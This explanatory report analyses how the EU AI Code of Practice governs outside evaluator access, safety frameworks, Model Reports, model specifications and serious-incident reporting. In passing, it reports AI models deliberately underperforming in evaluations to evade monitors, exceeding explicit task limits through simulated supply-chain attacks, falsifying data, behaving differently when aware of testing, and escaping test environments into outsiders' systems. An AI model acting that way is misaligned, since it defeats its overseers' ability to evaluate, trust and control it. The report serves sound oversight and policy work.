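Once the model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for selecting applicants, so that researchers not picked before release can apply. Similarly safe models are exempt from this requirement too, but a failed search for evaluators is not grounds for exemption here.

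Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, whether legally, such as by suing them, or technically, such as by closing their accounts. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

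These terms are good for researchers a company has accepted, but it is less clear that they protect someone who tests a model through an ordinary customer account.

### Who tested what in 2025

Outside testing began before the Code. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Private testers include METR and Apollo Research, which checks models for deception and scheming.

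The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison also covers outside testing, based on the eight developers' published documents and survey answers.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest continuous access | Deepest access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI, Apollo Research | Not given | Early versions, through a programming interface | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
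| OpenAI, GPT-5 | METR, Apollo Research, AISI, CAISI, SecureBio and others | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only or base model | Testers, freely for tests of the released model; with approval for earlier tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Three to five weeks | Safety filters off | Google's own experts wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base model | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
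| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Not given | Helpful-only or base model | Testers, freely after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

OpenAI named the most testers by far, and they covered biology, hacking, deception and autonomy. One of them, Microsoft's red team, belongs to a large OpenAI shareholder, so the AI Office might reasonably question whether it counts as independent. OpenAI's longest test period was shorter than the four weeks in the Code's example. xAI allowed more than enough time but didn't name its testers, so outsiders can't check their qualifications or independence.

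Google's outside testers chose their own methods and gave Google their data and analyses. Google's staff then rated the severity of the results and wrote them up. The Code calls for evaluators who are free to reach their own conclusions. If Google made the final judgement, its testers were closer to suppliers of evidence than to independent evaluators, although their analyses may have contained firm conclusions.

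None of the developers reported letting outsiders examine a model's internal workings, though the Code lists this among the kinds of access that may be appropriate. Such access may matter more as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. An outside team that sees only the model's answers and written reasoning could easily miss this.

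The timing also varied, with OpenAI's outside testers finishing after the company had put the model into broad internal use and xAI's finishing before that stage. The full assessment is only due before market release, so OpenAI's timing isn't clearly a breach. But a model that works against its overseers could do so during internal use, before it is released.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have kept using outside testers. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that METR had tested the model and agreed that it remained well below the ability of Anthropic's engineers in AI research and development. Anthropic reported similar agreement for Mythos 5.1 in September, but METR had relied mainly on Anthropic's own information, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds.

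AISI and Apollo Research both tested GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, AISI found that the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task, even when the limits were explicit. For example, it carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on. Apollo found that Astra falsified data much less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

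Outside evaluators can also disagree with a company about what a result means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both judged Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in the tests where it acted against real people. But they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. If Anthropic had run the tests alone, the public would probably have heard only one explanation.

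Outside evaluators don't always get to test the version of a model that customers receive. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, it said it had fixed a problem AISI had found in the model's cyber safeguards, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. That slightly overstates the problem, since OpenAI also cited outside red-teamers, but it is a fair criticism of how limited AISI's role was.

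In September, AISI lost early access altogether for a time. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first, though similar American organisations had access, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

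On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from Britain's AISI until American authorities had reviewed them (cited in Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The administration reportedly wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). According to the Telegraph, the White House had dropped the request by 11 October (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

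The Code has no exception for a government's request. A signatory that had planned to rely on AISI would have needed another qualified evaluator, or proof that it had searched and found none. METR and CAISI could replace some of AISI's testing, but the episode shows how quickly a company can lose a tester for reasons unrelated to the tester's competence.

### ENISA's tests of Mythos 5

The EU has more direct access to these models through ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 "and is now testing it", according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He added that ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Gouin-Peyrot (2026) reports in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne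 teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* that ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and Astra, but for Astra, Regnier confirmed only access.

These tests don't fulfil Anthropic's duty to have Mythos 5 evaluated before release. ENISA got the model three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still couldn't access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). ENISA was looking at the model's ability to find weaknesses in software. This ability is useful for defending European networks, but it bears on only one of the four risks that signatories must always assess. The tests might count towards the access that Anthropic owes evaluators after release, if ENISA is assessing the model's dangers and not just using its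 abilities.

### Are short access and company control justified?

Critics say, with good evidence, that outside testers get too little time and that developers choose the testers and can hold back their results. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1. The Code lets the company choose any qualified, independent tester. When METR evaluated GPT-5 under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR said this condition applied to none of the other reports on its website.

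Developers have reasonable security grounds for limiting access. A model without safeguards is dangerous to share, and AISI's experience with Mythos 5 shows that even a skilled tester can lose control of an experiment. These risks support strict conditions on where and how people test, but not shorter tests, since hurried testers are more likely to make mistakes setting up the experiment.

Secrecy is a weaker reason for letting companies control what evaluators publish. Testers may see unreleased products and details of how the company built them, so it is fair to let the company remove trade secrets from a report. Requiring approval from its communications department is harder to justify, because the company can then object to conclusions as well as confidential details. The Code's 30-day limit on delaying publication is part of its rules on access after release. The Code gives evaluators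 no clear right to publish the results of tests done before release, so a company could send an unflattering report to the AI Office and keep it from the public.

Qualified testers do seem to be in short supply. AISI, METR and Apollo Research appear repeatedly in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's records. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks, and a single team testing them one after another for 20 business days each would need twelve weeks. But Anthropic set that pace, and it could give testers more time by sharing models earlier or releasing them less often. The Code's exception for companies that can't find a tester doesn't cover those that give a tester too little time.

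### Would current practice satisfy the Code?

On the public evidence, OpenAI comes closest to meeting the requirement. It names its testers, they cover most of the required risks, and some of them have used versions without safeguards. Its weak points are testing time, the missing check on GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and harmful manipulation, for which the 2025 comparison lists no outside tester. Anthropic probably meets the requirement for loss of control, since AISI, Apollo Research and METR have all examined its models. But the testers the institute listed for Sonnet 4.5 looked only at misalignment, which would not be enough for the other three risks.

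The 2025 comparison can't establish whether Google and xAI comply. Google reported outside tests of autonomous systems, hacking, weapons and societal risk, so its coverage may be as broad as OpenAI's, but it would have to show the AI Office that the testers reached their own conclusions. xAI would have to show almost everything, including who its testers were and which risks they examined.

In November 2025, the institute found that Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba reported no outside testing. If that hasn't changed, their practice would not satisfy the Code. None of the three has signed the Code, so they are not in breach of it, and the Act's wording leaves room for internal testing. But they would still have to persuade the Commission that their evaluations reflect the state of the art, which is difficult with internal tests alone when their main competitors routinely use outside evaluators.

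## Written risk frameworks and the report due for each model

Under the Code, a company must use criteria already written into its Framework, not test results alone, to decide whether it may release a model. It must then explain its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The Act doesn't mention either document. Article 55 only requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate the risks, and signatories to the Code's safety chapter use the two documents to show that they have done so.

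A company that already publishes a safety policy and system cards has much of the text it needs. It is more likely to lack a measurable definition of "too dangerous" and a written argument for going ahead with the model.

### What a Framework has to contain

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* generally requires signatories to define tiers for each systemic risk. A tier is a measurable level of capability, such as being able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided. At least one tier must be above the model's current capability. Signatories must use tiers for the four risks they all have to assess, but for any other risk they may use different criteria if tiers don't suit it.

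For each tier, the company outlines the safeguards it would need. It also forecasts when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. For example, it might estimate a 50 per cent chance of passing the next cyber tier by the following June, and state its assumptions. The forecast helps the company start work on safeguards early enough, since better protection for model weights can take a long time to build.

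The Framework must also explain who is responsible for what. The Code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- The executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work, and may not also run research or products.
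- An internal audit function or its equivalent checks the arrangements and reports to the board.

The ban on combining the last two executive jobs matters because a head of product has launch dates to meet. Companies may divide the work differently, but then they lose the presumption.

| Document | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Framework | Approved within the company no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and no later than two weeks before market release; sent to the AI Office within five business days of approval |
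| Framework review | Every 12 months from market release, or sooner if something seriously undermines the Framework |
| Model Report | With the AI Office by market release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | With the AI Office within five business days of approval; at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with exceptions |
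| Public summaries of both | Only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk; no deadline |

Because notification can be due before a training run begins, the Framework can be due before the model exists. When the company reviews its Framework, it must list each time it departed from it and explain why. Many companies already promise to review their policies, but keeping a written record of their own lapses, which the AI Office can ask to see, is more demanding.

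### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

After the full assessment, the company compares the results with its risk tiers and decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the tests, the testers failed to bring out its full ability, or users find a way around the safeguards.

If the risk is acceptable, the company may proceed. If it isn't, or soon won't be, the company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. The rule covers development and internal use as well as release, so a company can't keep training a model it considers unacceptably dangerous, even if no customer has it.

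Each company decides what "acceptable" means, which is a weakness in the requirement. A company could set a tier so high that no model would reach it for years. The drafters had little choice, since there is no agreed figure for how likely an AI-assisted epidemic may be before a company should hold a model back. They required each company to justify its criteria in a document that the AI Office sees without redactions. How much the requirement restrains a company therefore depends heavily on whether the AI Office is willing to reject a poor justification.

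### METR's example of a Framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample of such a document, written as if by an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the Code and, to a lesser extent, on METR's own survey of what company safety policies had in common. A November version marks which passages come from the Code or the Act, which from California's law, and which from neither.

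One of its tiers is for a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own at no greater cost than human experts. METR's test for this is whether the model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. If a company has 40 such challenges, a model reaches the tier by solving 20. If the model solves only 17, the company must still ask, because of the safety margin, whether better tools would have let it solve three more.

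Before developing a model that reaches this tier, the imaginary company must be able to stop most attackers from stealing its weights. Before releasing the model, the company must check the identity of customers who want to use the model's advanced hacking abilities. Companies with safety policies would recognise this way of matching safeguards to abilities.

In its example, METR also had to add forecasts for higher tiers, qualifications for testers, access for outside evaluators after release, and rules for the reports that go to the AI Office. The example also schedules lighter tests, with one round at each doubling of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. If effective compute grew from 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the company would run three such rounds. Most of these additions commit the company to a procedure and require more management than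 scientific work.

METR's example Framework is a template, so some gaps are natural, but a developer that copied it and filled in the blanks could still fall short of the Code, which requires a Framework to be state of the art. METR doesn't consider the example state of the art. It warned that the descriptions of tiers don't always explain how to measure them and that the safeguards might not be sufficient. It also left a blank where the company must justify its choice of test points.

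### How twelve company policies scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of real policies. The researchers scored twelve published policies on 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

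The researchers also calculated that a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Best existing commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The combined score is good evidence that stronger promises are practical, since some company has already made each of them. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy arrangements from other industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored nothing for internal audit. Both are among the arrangements the Code describes most precisely. Risk analysis is harder because its methods are still immature, and even the combined policy scored only 39 per cent on it.

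Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Many policies also said the company "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, but did not make clear who would make the final decision.

These percentages don't measure compliance with EU law. The criteria are adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power, finance and other older industries, and are sometimes stricter than the Code. For example, companies earn points for setting a maximum level of risk that combines probability and severity, but the Code lets them define their risk tiers by capability alone, so a company could lose points for a lawful choice. A company could also score well and still break the Code by ignoring its own policy, since the researchers assessed what companies had promised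 in public, not what they did.

The study is still useful where the two standards overlap. A signatory that sent the AI Office a policy with unmeasurable thresholds and no clear decision-maker would not meet the Code, however well it ran its tests. Many of the policies reviewed in 2025 had at least one of these faults. Companies may have given the AI Office fuller versions, and some have since revised their public ones.

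### What a Model Report adds to a system card

Like a good system card, a Model Report describes how the company built and tested the model, what the model can do and what safeguards it has. Some cards cover only this much, or less. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) describes the model's inputs, outputs and tools, and rules out high-risk uses, such as autonomous medical decisions, that lack human oversight and expert checks. The Code also requires a description of how people have used the model and are expected to use it, and a list of excluded uses doesn't show whether doctors rely on the model for medical decisions anyway.

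The largest addition is the company's reasons for proceeding. The company must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, state its safety margin, and describe how it reached the decision and whether outsiders influenced that decision. It must also list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For example, a company might write that its case for release depends on its biology filter and would fail if someone published a reliable way to bypass the filter. If that happened, the company would have to update the report.

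The company must also describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, and report anything that materially changes the wider risk, such as a new way of improving models or a training method that makes models' reasoning harder to read. Few companies would put such closely guarded information in a system card, but they can give it to the AI Office because the Act protects its confidentiality.

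Along with the outside testers' reports, the company must attach any independent security reviews, where confidentiality agreements allow.

The deadline is also stricter than earlier practice. In April 2025, before the Code existed, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. According to Fortune, Google later published a short one and promised a more complete report "once per model family", and OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

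Neither position would necessarily satisfy the Code. A company may cover several models in one report only if the assessment of one can't be understood without the others. If it deliberately changes a model enough to require an updated report, it must finish the update before it puts the changed version on the market. A model like GPT-4.1 needs a report if it legally counts as a systemic-risk model, whether or not its developer considers it "frontier".

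A company that can't finish its model report on time may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. Its interim report must include the reasons for proceeding and the material changes, but the detailed results can come later. This order makes sense because a company should know why its model is safe enough before selling it.

The six-monthly update will probably matter less than it appears. It applies only to a company's most capable models, and not if a more capable one is due for release within a month. Anthropic released three models in ten weeks in the autumn of 2026, so a model may seldom remain among its company's most capable long enough for its report to need an update.

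The public summary of a Model Report only has to cover results and safeguards at a high level, and the company can remove sensitive commercial details. The company does not have to publish a summary if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, a qualifying reference model. Anthropic's system cards already contain much more detail than the summary requires.

### What the Code requires of a model specification

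In the Model Report, companies must also describe how they intend the model to behave. Developers call this description a model specification. It must cover the principles the model should follow, how the model should rank principles and instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt, meaning the instructions it receives before a user types anything. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude already covered much of this. The Code doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

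Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research group GovAI, proposes an answer. Chan argues that the purpose of a specification is to help the AI Office judge whether the company's safeguards suit the risks. It should therefore meet four criteria:

- It includes every intended behaviour that could significantly affect systemic risk.
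- It gives enough detail about each principle to settle what the principle means for that risk.
- It explains how the model should handle significant conflicts between principles and instructions.
- It includes the system prompts of all the company's own products that use the model.

An instruction not to help anyone obtain a chemical weapon, for example, doesn't specify whether the model may explain how such weapons work. The answer affects both students and would-be attackers, so Chan would require the company to state it. Chan counts more than 30 principles in OpenAI's December 2025 specification and over 800 pairs that could conflict. (Thirty principles make only 435 pairs, and it takes at least 41 to make more than 800.) Companies would have to resolve only the conflicts that significantly affect systemic risk.

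The fourth criterion is the most contestable, because the Code refers to "the system prompt" in the singular. Chan points out that prompts for a single model can differ in ways that matter. For example, xAI gave Grok 4 an instruction about non-partisan answers in its chat product but not in its API. The Code's preamble also calls for reading its terms in light of their purpose, which favours Chan's interpretation. However, the brief is one researcher's view and doesn't bind the AI Office.

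OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In outline, the document meets the first criterion fairly well, since the values and the accompanying requirement of human oversight relate to misuse, manipulation and loss of control. The AI Office could look for omissions by comparing the document with the behaviours OpenAI tests for.

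The second criterion is harder to meet with the new approach. OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style, which hardly affects systemic risk, but it also wants more capable models to use judgement where their instructions don't apply. This may well improve their behaviour in unforeseen situations, but a regulator can check a rule with worked examples more easily than it can check judgement. OpenAI would therefore need to keep precise rules for the most serious risks.

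OpenAI gives an order of priority for conflicts. A model must stay within firm boundaries set by the company. Within those boundaries, it should serve what people value, and their instructions are normally the best guide to that. This order settles what the model should do when a user asks for something the boundaries forbid, but it helps less when an instruction seems to go against the user's own interests.

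The Model Spec can't meet the fourth criterion on its own, because it isn't a system prompt. When Chan checked in March, xAI had published several of its system prompts and Anthropic had published those for its apps, but OpenAI and Google hadn't published theirs. OpenAI can still comply by giving its prompts to the AI Office.

### Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is a good test of how close public documents have come to a Model Report. Its headings follow the Code closely and show which subjects Google covered, but not how well it covered them.

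| What a Model Report needs | Corresponding part of Google's report |
|---|---|
| Assessment of the four compulsory risks | Separate assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control |
| How the company elicited the model's abilities | A general section, with further ones for cyber and manipulation |
| Outside testing | A general section, with further ones for weapons, cyber and manipulation |
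| Safeguards and how well they hold | Sections on training, live filters, monitoring and trusted access, and on resistance to jailbreaks |
| Reasons for proceeding | Conclusions for each of the four risks |
| Conditions that would undermine those reasons | Key assumptions behind the loss-of-control assessment |

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) used the company's own list of risks and treated misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) as an exploratory subject. The Argon report, by contrast, gives loss of control about 30 pages or more. It gives harmful manipulation about 15 pages, more than it gives weapons or cyber. Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 had about two pages on malicious influence campaigns.

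The public report matches the Code least clearly on the reasons for proceeding. Besides concluding whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, Google would have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable, how large a margin it had left, and who decided to release the model. Judging by their headings, the sections on individual risks assess capabilities and may not include this explanation. It may appear in the executive summary or the overview of the assessment, or Google may have given it only to the AI Office. The public report therefore doesn't clearly show that Google met this part of the Code, and it certainly doesn't show a breach.

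The section on key assumptions is more promising, because if Google states what must remain true for its loss-of-control assessment to hold, the AI Office can later ask whether it is still true. But the Code requires providers to state such conditions for the whole justification, including the parts about weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

Argon's staged release makes it less clear when its Model Report was due. Google first released Argon only to selected users, on 30 September (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), and opened it to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The Code lists restricting access as an example of a safeguard. But if any of the first users were customers in the EU, Google had already placed the model on the market, and the report was due on 30 September. With the full extension of 15 business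 days, Google would have had until 21 October.

### Frameworks revised since the Code

Google has revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice since the Code came out. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the third version in September 2025, which added harmful manipulation and an explicit decision on whether risks were acceptable, both of which the Code requires.

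Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed in April. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains that the new version added "tracked" levels of capability, which trigger an assessment before a model reaches the critical level. The new version also strengthened security against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a government. The Code requires companies to protect their models against the same two groups, though Google may have had other reasons for the change. The reviewers considered the new version an improvement but criticised how little it had on governance and how much it left to Google's judgement.

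The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) made a similar criticism in July. It urged Google to establish who has the authority to decide, appoint an executive risk officer and submit to independent audits. It recommended that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The Code doesn't forbid such an override, since somebody has to make the final decision. But a signatory must describe in the Model Report how it made its decision, so the AI Office should learn of any override that led to a release.

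In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Three months later, the Code required signatories to cover harmful manipulation. OpenAI is a signatory, and its governance framework of May 2026 reversed the earlier removal by covering that risk.

In the same April 2025 revision, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. The argument for measuring risk this way is that if a dangerous ability is already freely available, one more model with it adds little harm. That is sometimes true, but another model can still reach new users or be easier to misuse. Under the Code, a company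 that relied on this argument would have to justify it to the AI Office for each risk.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It argued that stopping while its competitors carried on would not make the world safer. As a signatory, it is still committed to developing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It can rewrite the criteria for that decision, but it must send the AI Office the new version with a log of what it changed and why. The public has no right to see the full log, and the SaferAI researchers observed that without such a log, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise.

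## Monitoring use after release and reporting serious incidents

A company writes most of a Model Report before any customer has used the model, so its reasons for releasing the model depend partly on guesses about how people will use it. The Code therefore requires signatories to monitor each model from the day they place it on the market until they retire it. Article 55(1)(c) also requires every provider of a systemic-risk model, whether or not it signed the Code, to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.

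Developers had watched for misuse by their customers for years before these duties applied, but they had far less practice reporting their own accidents. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' systems.

### What a company has to watch for

The European Commission's safety chapter requires signatories to collect information that could change their decision that a risk is acceptable or show that the Model Report needs an update. They must also make their best effort to collect the information they need to forecast when their models will reach higher risk tiers.

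The chapter lists eleven monitoring methods, which signatories must consider but need not all adopt. They include feedback from users, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find faults), searches of public forums and known malware, and analysis of logs in ways that protect users' privacy. Signatories can also monitor things outsiders can't see, such as a model's hidden reasoning. A company that sells products built on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must, however, monitor the model inside them.

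In the earlier hospital scenario, a company might have released its model assuming that its filters would stop nearly all attempts to plan a break-in. After release, it could count the accounts it banned for such attempts, look for its model's output in captured malware and ask security firms what they were seeing. If far more attackers were getting through than it had assumed, it would have to reconsider whether the risk was acceptable.

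A developer that posts its model's weights for download has no logs of what people do with them on their own machines. It has to rely on public evidence of use and other people's reports, so its monitoring will be weaker than for a model it runs only on its own servers, however hard it tries.

### What developers already did

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what developers had published about misuse and incidents. The table covers the five Western companies.

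| Developer | Public reports on misuse | Promise to notify governments | Procedure for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed reports in March and August 2025, and statistics on bans | Will tell a US government body if a model needs more than its second level of protection | None found |
| OpenAI | Regular reports since February 2024 | None found | None found |
| Google DeepMind | A report in January 2025 | Aims to tell authorities if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety | None found |
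| Meta | Quarterly reports on its platforms, but none on frontier models | None found | None found |
| xAI | None found | None found | None found |

OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor use. In its reports, OpenAI names groups behind influence operations, describes their tactics and says how many accounts it closed. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, appeals it receives and reports it makes of child sexual abuse material. Both also pay outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic has run a bounty for jailbreaks since 2024, and OpenAI has a Safety Bug Bounty for finding ways to misuse its products.

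That covers several of the Code's methods, but a misuse report mostly describes campaigns the company stopped, and the company chooses which ones to include. Readers don't learn how many campaigns it missed, or whether the total amount of misuse is still consistent with the risk estimate used to justify the release. Signatories to the Code must make that comparison, but they don't have to publish it.

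Some developers had also prepared for emergencies. OpenAI told the institute that it could withdraw a model update worldwide, and had done so after one made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, described a plan with a named commander, a 24-hour rota and a way to restore an earlier model within 12 hours.

Reporting to a regulator was the clear gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The institute could not tell how they used the agreement, and sharing information with competitors does not replace reporting to the AI Office. Chinese rules already required developers in China to report incidents to the authorities, but those rules mainly cover illegal content.

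The institute relied on published documents and survey answers, so the five companies may have had internal procedures it did not see. Still, the legal duty had applied for three months by then, and all the companies except Meta had signed the chapter that explains how to meet it.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

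- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the confusion this causes. A company can't look up how much property damage is "serious", or how indirect a cause can be and still count.

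It is unclear whether companies must report every serious cybersecurity breach. The Code sets a deadline for reporting them, including cases in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. But the Act's list of four harms doesn't include such breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A company could therefore argue that it has to report a breach only if the breach also caused one of those harms. That would be a risky argument for a signatory, because the Code is plainly meant to make companies report serious breaches. A bad breach will also often expose personal data, which could bring it under the list's fundamental rights category.

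Providers can more easily omit accidents that cause no serious harm from their reports. In draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) noted that the Act defines serious incidents but does not require anyone to report a mere "incident". The Code uses the term "near miss" for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must review their Frameworks if near misses suggest that a risk is unacceptable. If a serious incident follows, the signatory's report must include any related near misses. But a near miss alone has no reporting deadline, even though it may be the best warning the AI Office could get.

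### What the report contains and when it is due

Commitment 9 of the Code requires signatories to look for serious incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, downstream providers and others how to report an incident to the company or to the AI Office.

The first report covers seven points:

- when the incident started and ended;
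- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the material showing how the model was involved;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- anything it recommends that the authorities do.

Later reports add any relevant patterns from monitoring and an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The company must record anything it doesn't yet know. The Commission has published a template to make the reports more consistent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

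The deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, probably because the drafters were thinking of how fast the damage from a breach can spread. An attack on one network can reach others while the company is still writing its report.

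The reporting deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the count. For example, if a gang uses a signatory's model to break into a hospital's network and the company learns of the model's role on 1 March 2027, the deadline is counted from that date.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company learns that its model was involved |
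| 3 March | First report due if the attack has irreversibly disrupted the hospital |
| 6 March | First report due if it was a serious breach without such disruption |
| 3 April | Update due, four weeks after a first report on 6 March |
| 1 May | Second update due |
| 10 May | The company has repaired what harm it can and dealt with the related risks, so the incident counts as resolved |
| 9 July | Final report due, 60 days later |
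| 9 July 2032 | Earliest date on which the company may discard a record written on 9 July 2027 |

These dates would be the same even if the break-in had happened in January. A company that learns of incidents late therefore gets more time, which makes the duty to look for them important. The Code also allows delay in exceptional circumstances. A company can add similar incidents to its first report if they happen within the reporting period.

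These deadlines are commitments by signatories. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have only the Act's phrase "without undue delay" to go by.

The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares this with EU data protection law, where reporting a data breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. The firm doubts that the principle is certain to hold in practice. A company that expects its report to lead directly to a fine has a reason to read the definition of a serious incident narrowly.

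### Models that got out of their tests

In the incidents of 2026, models affected outsiders while their own developers were running them, mostly in tests or training. Companies' misuse teams were not looking for incidents of this kind.

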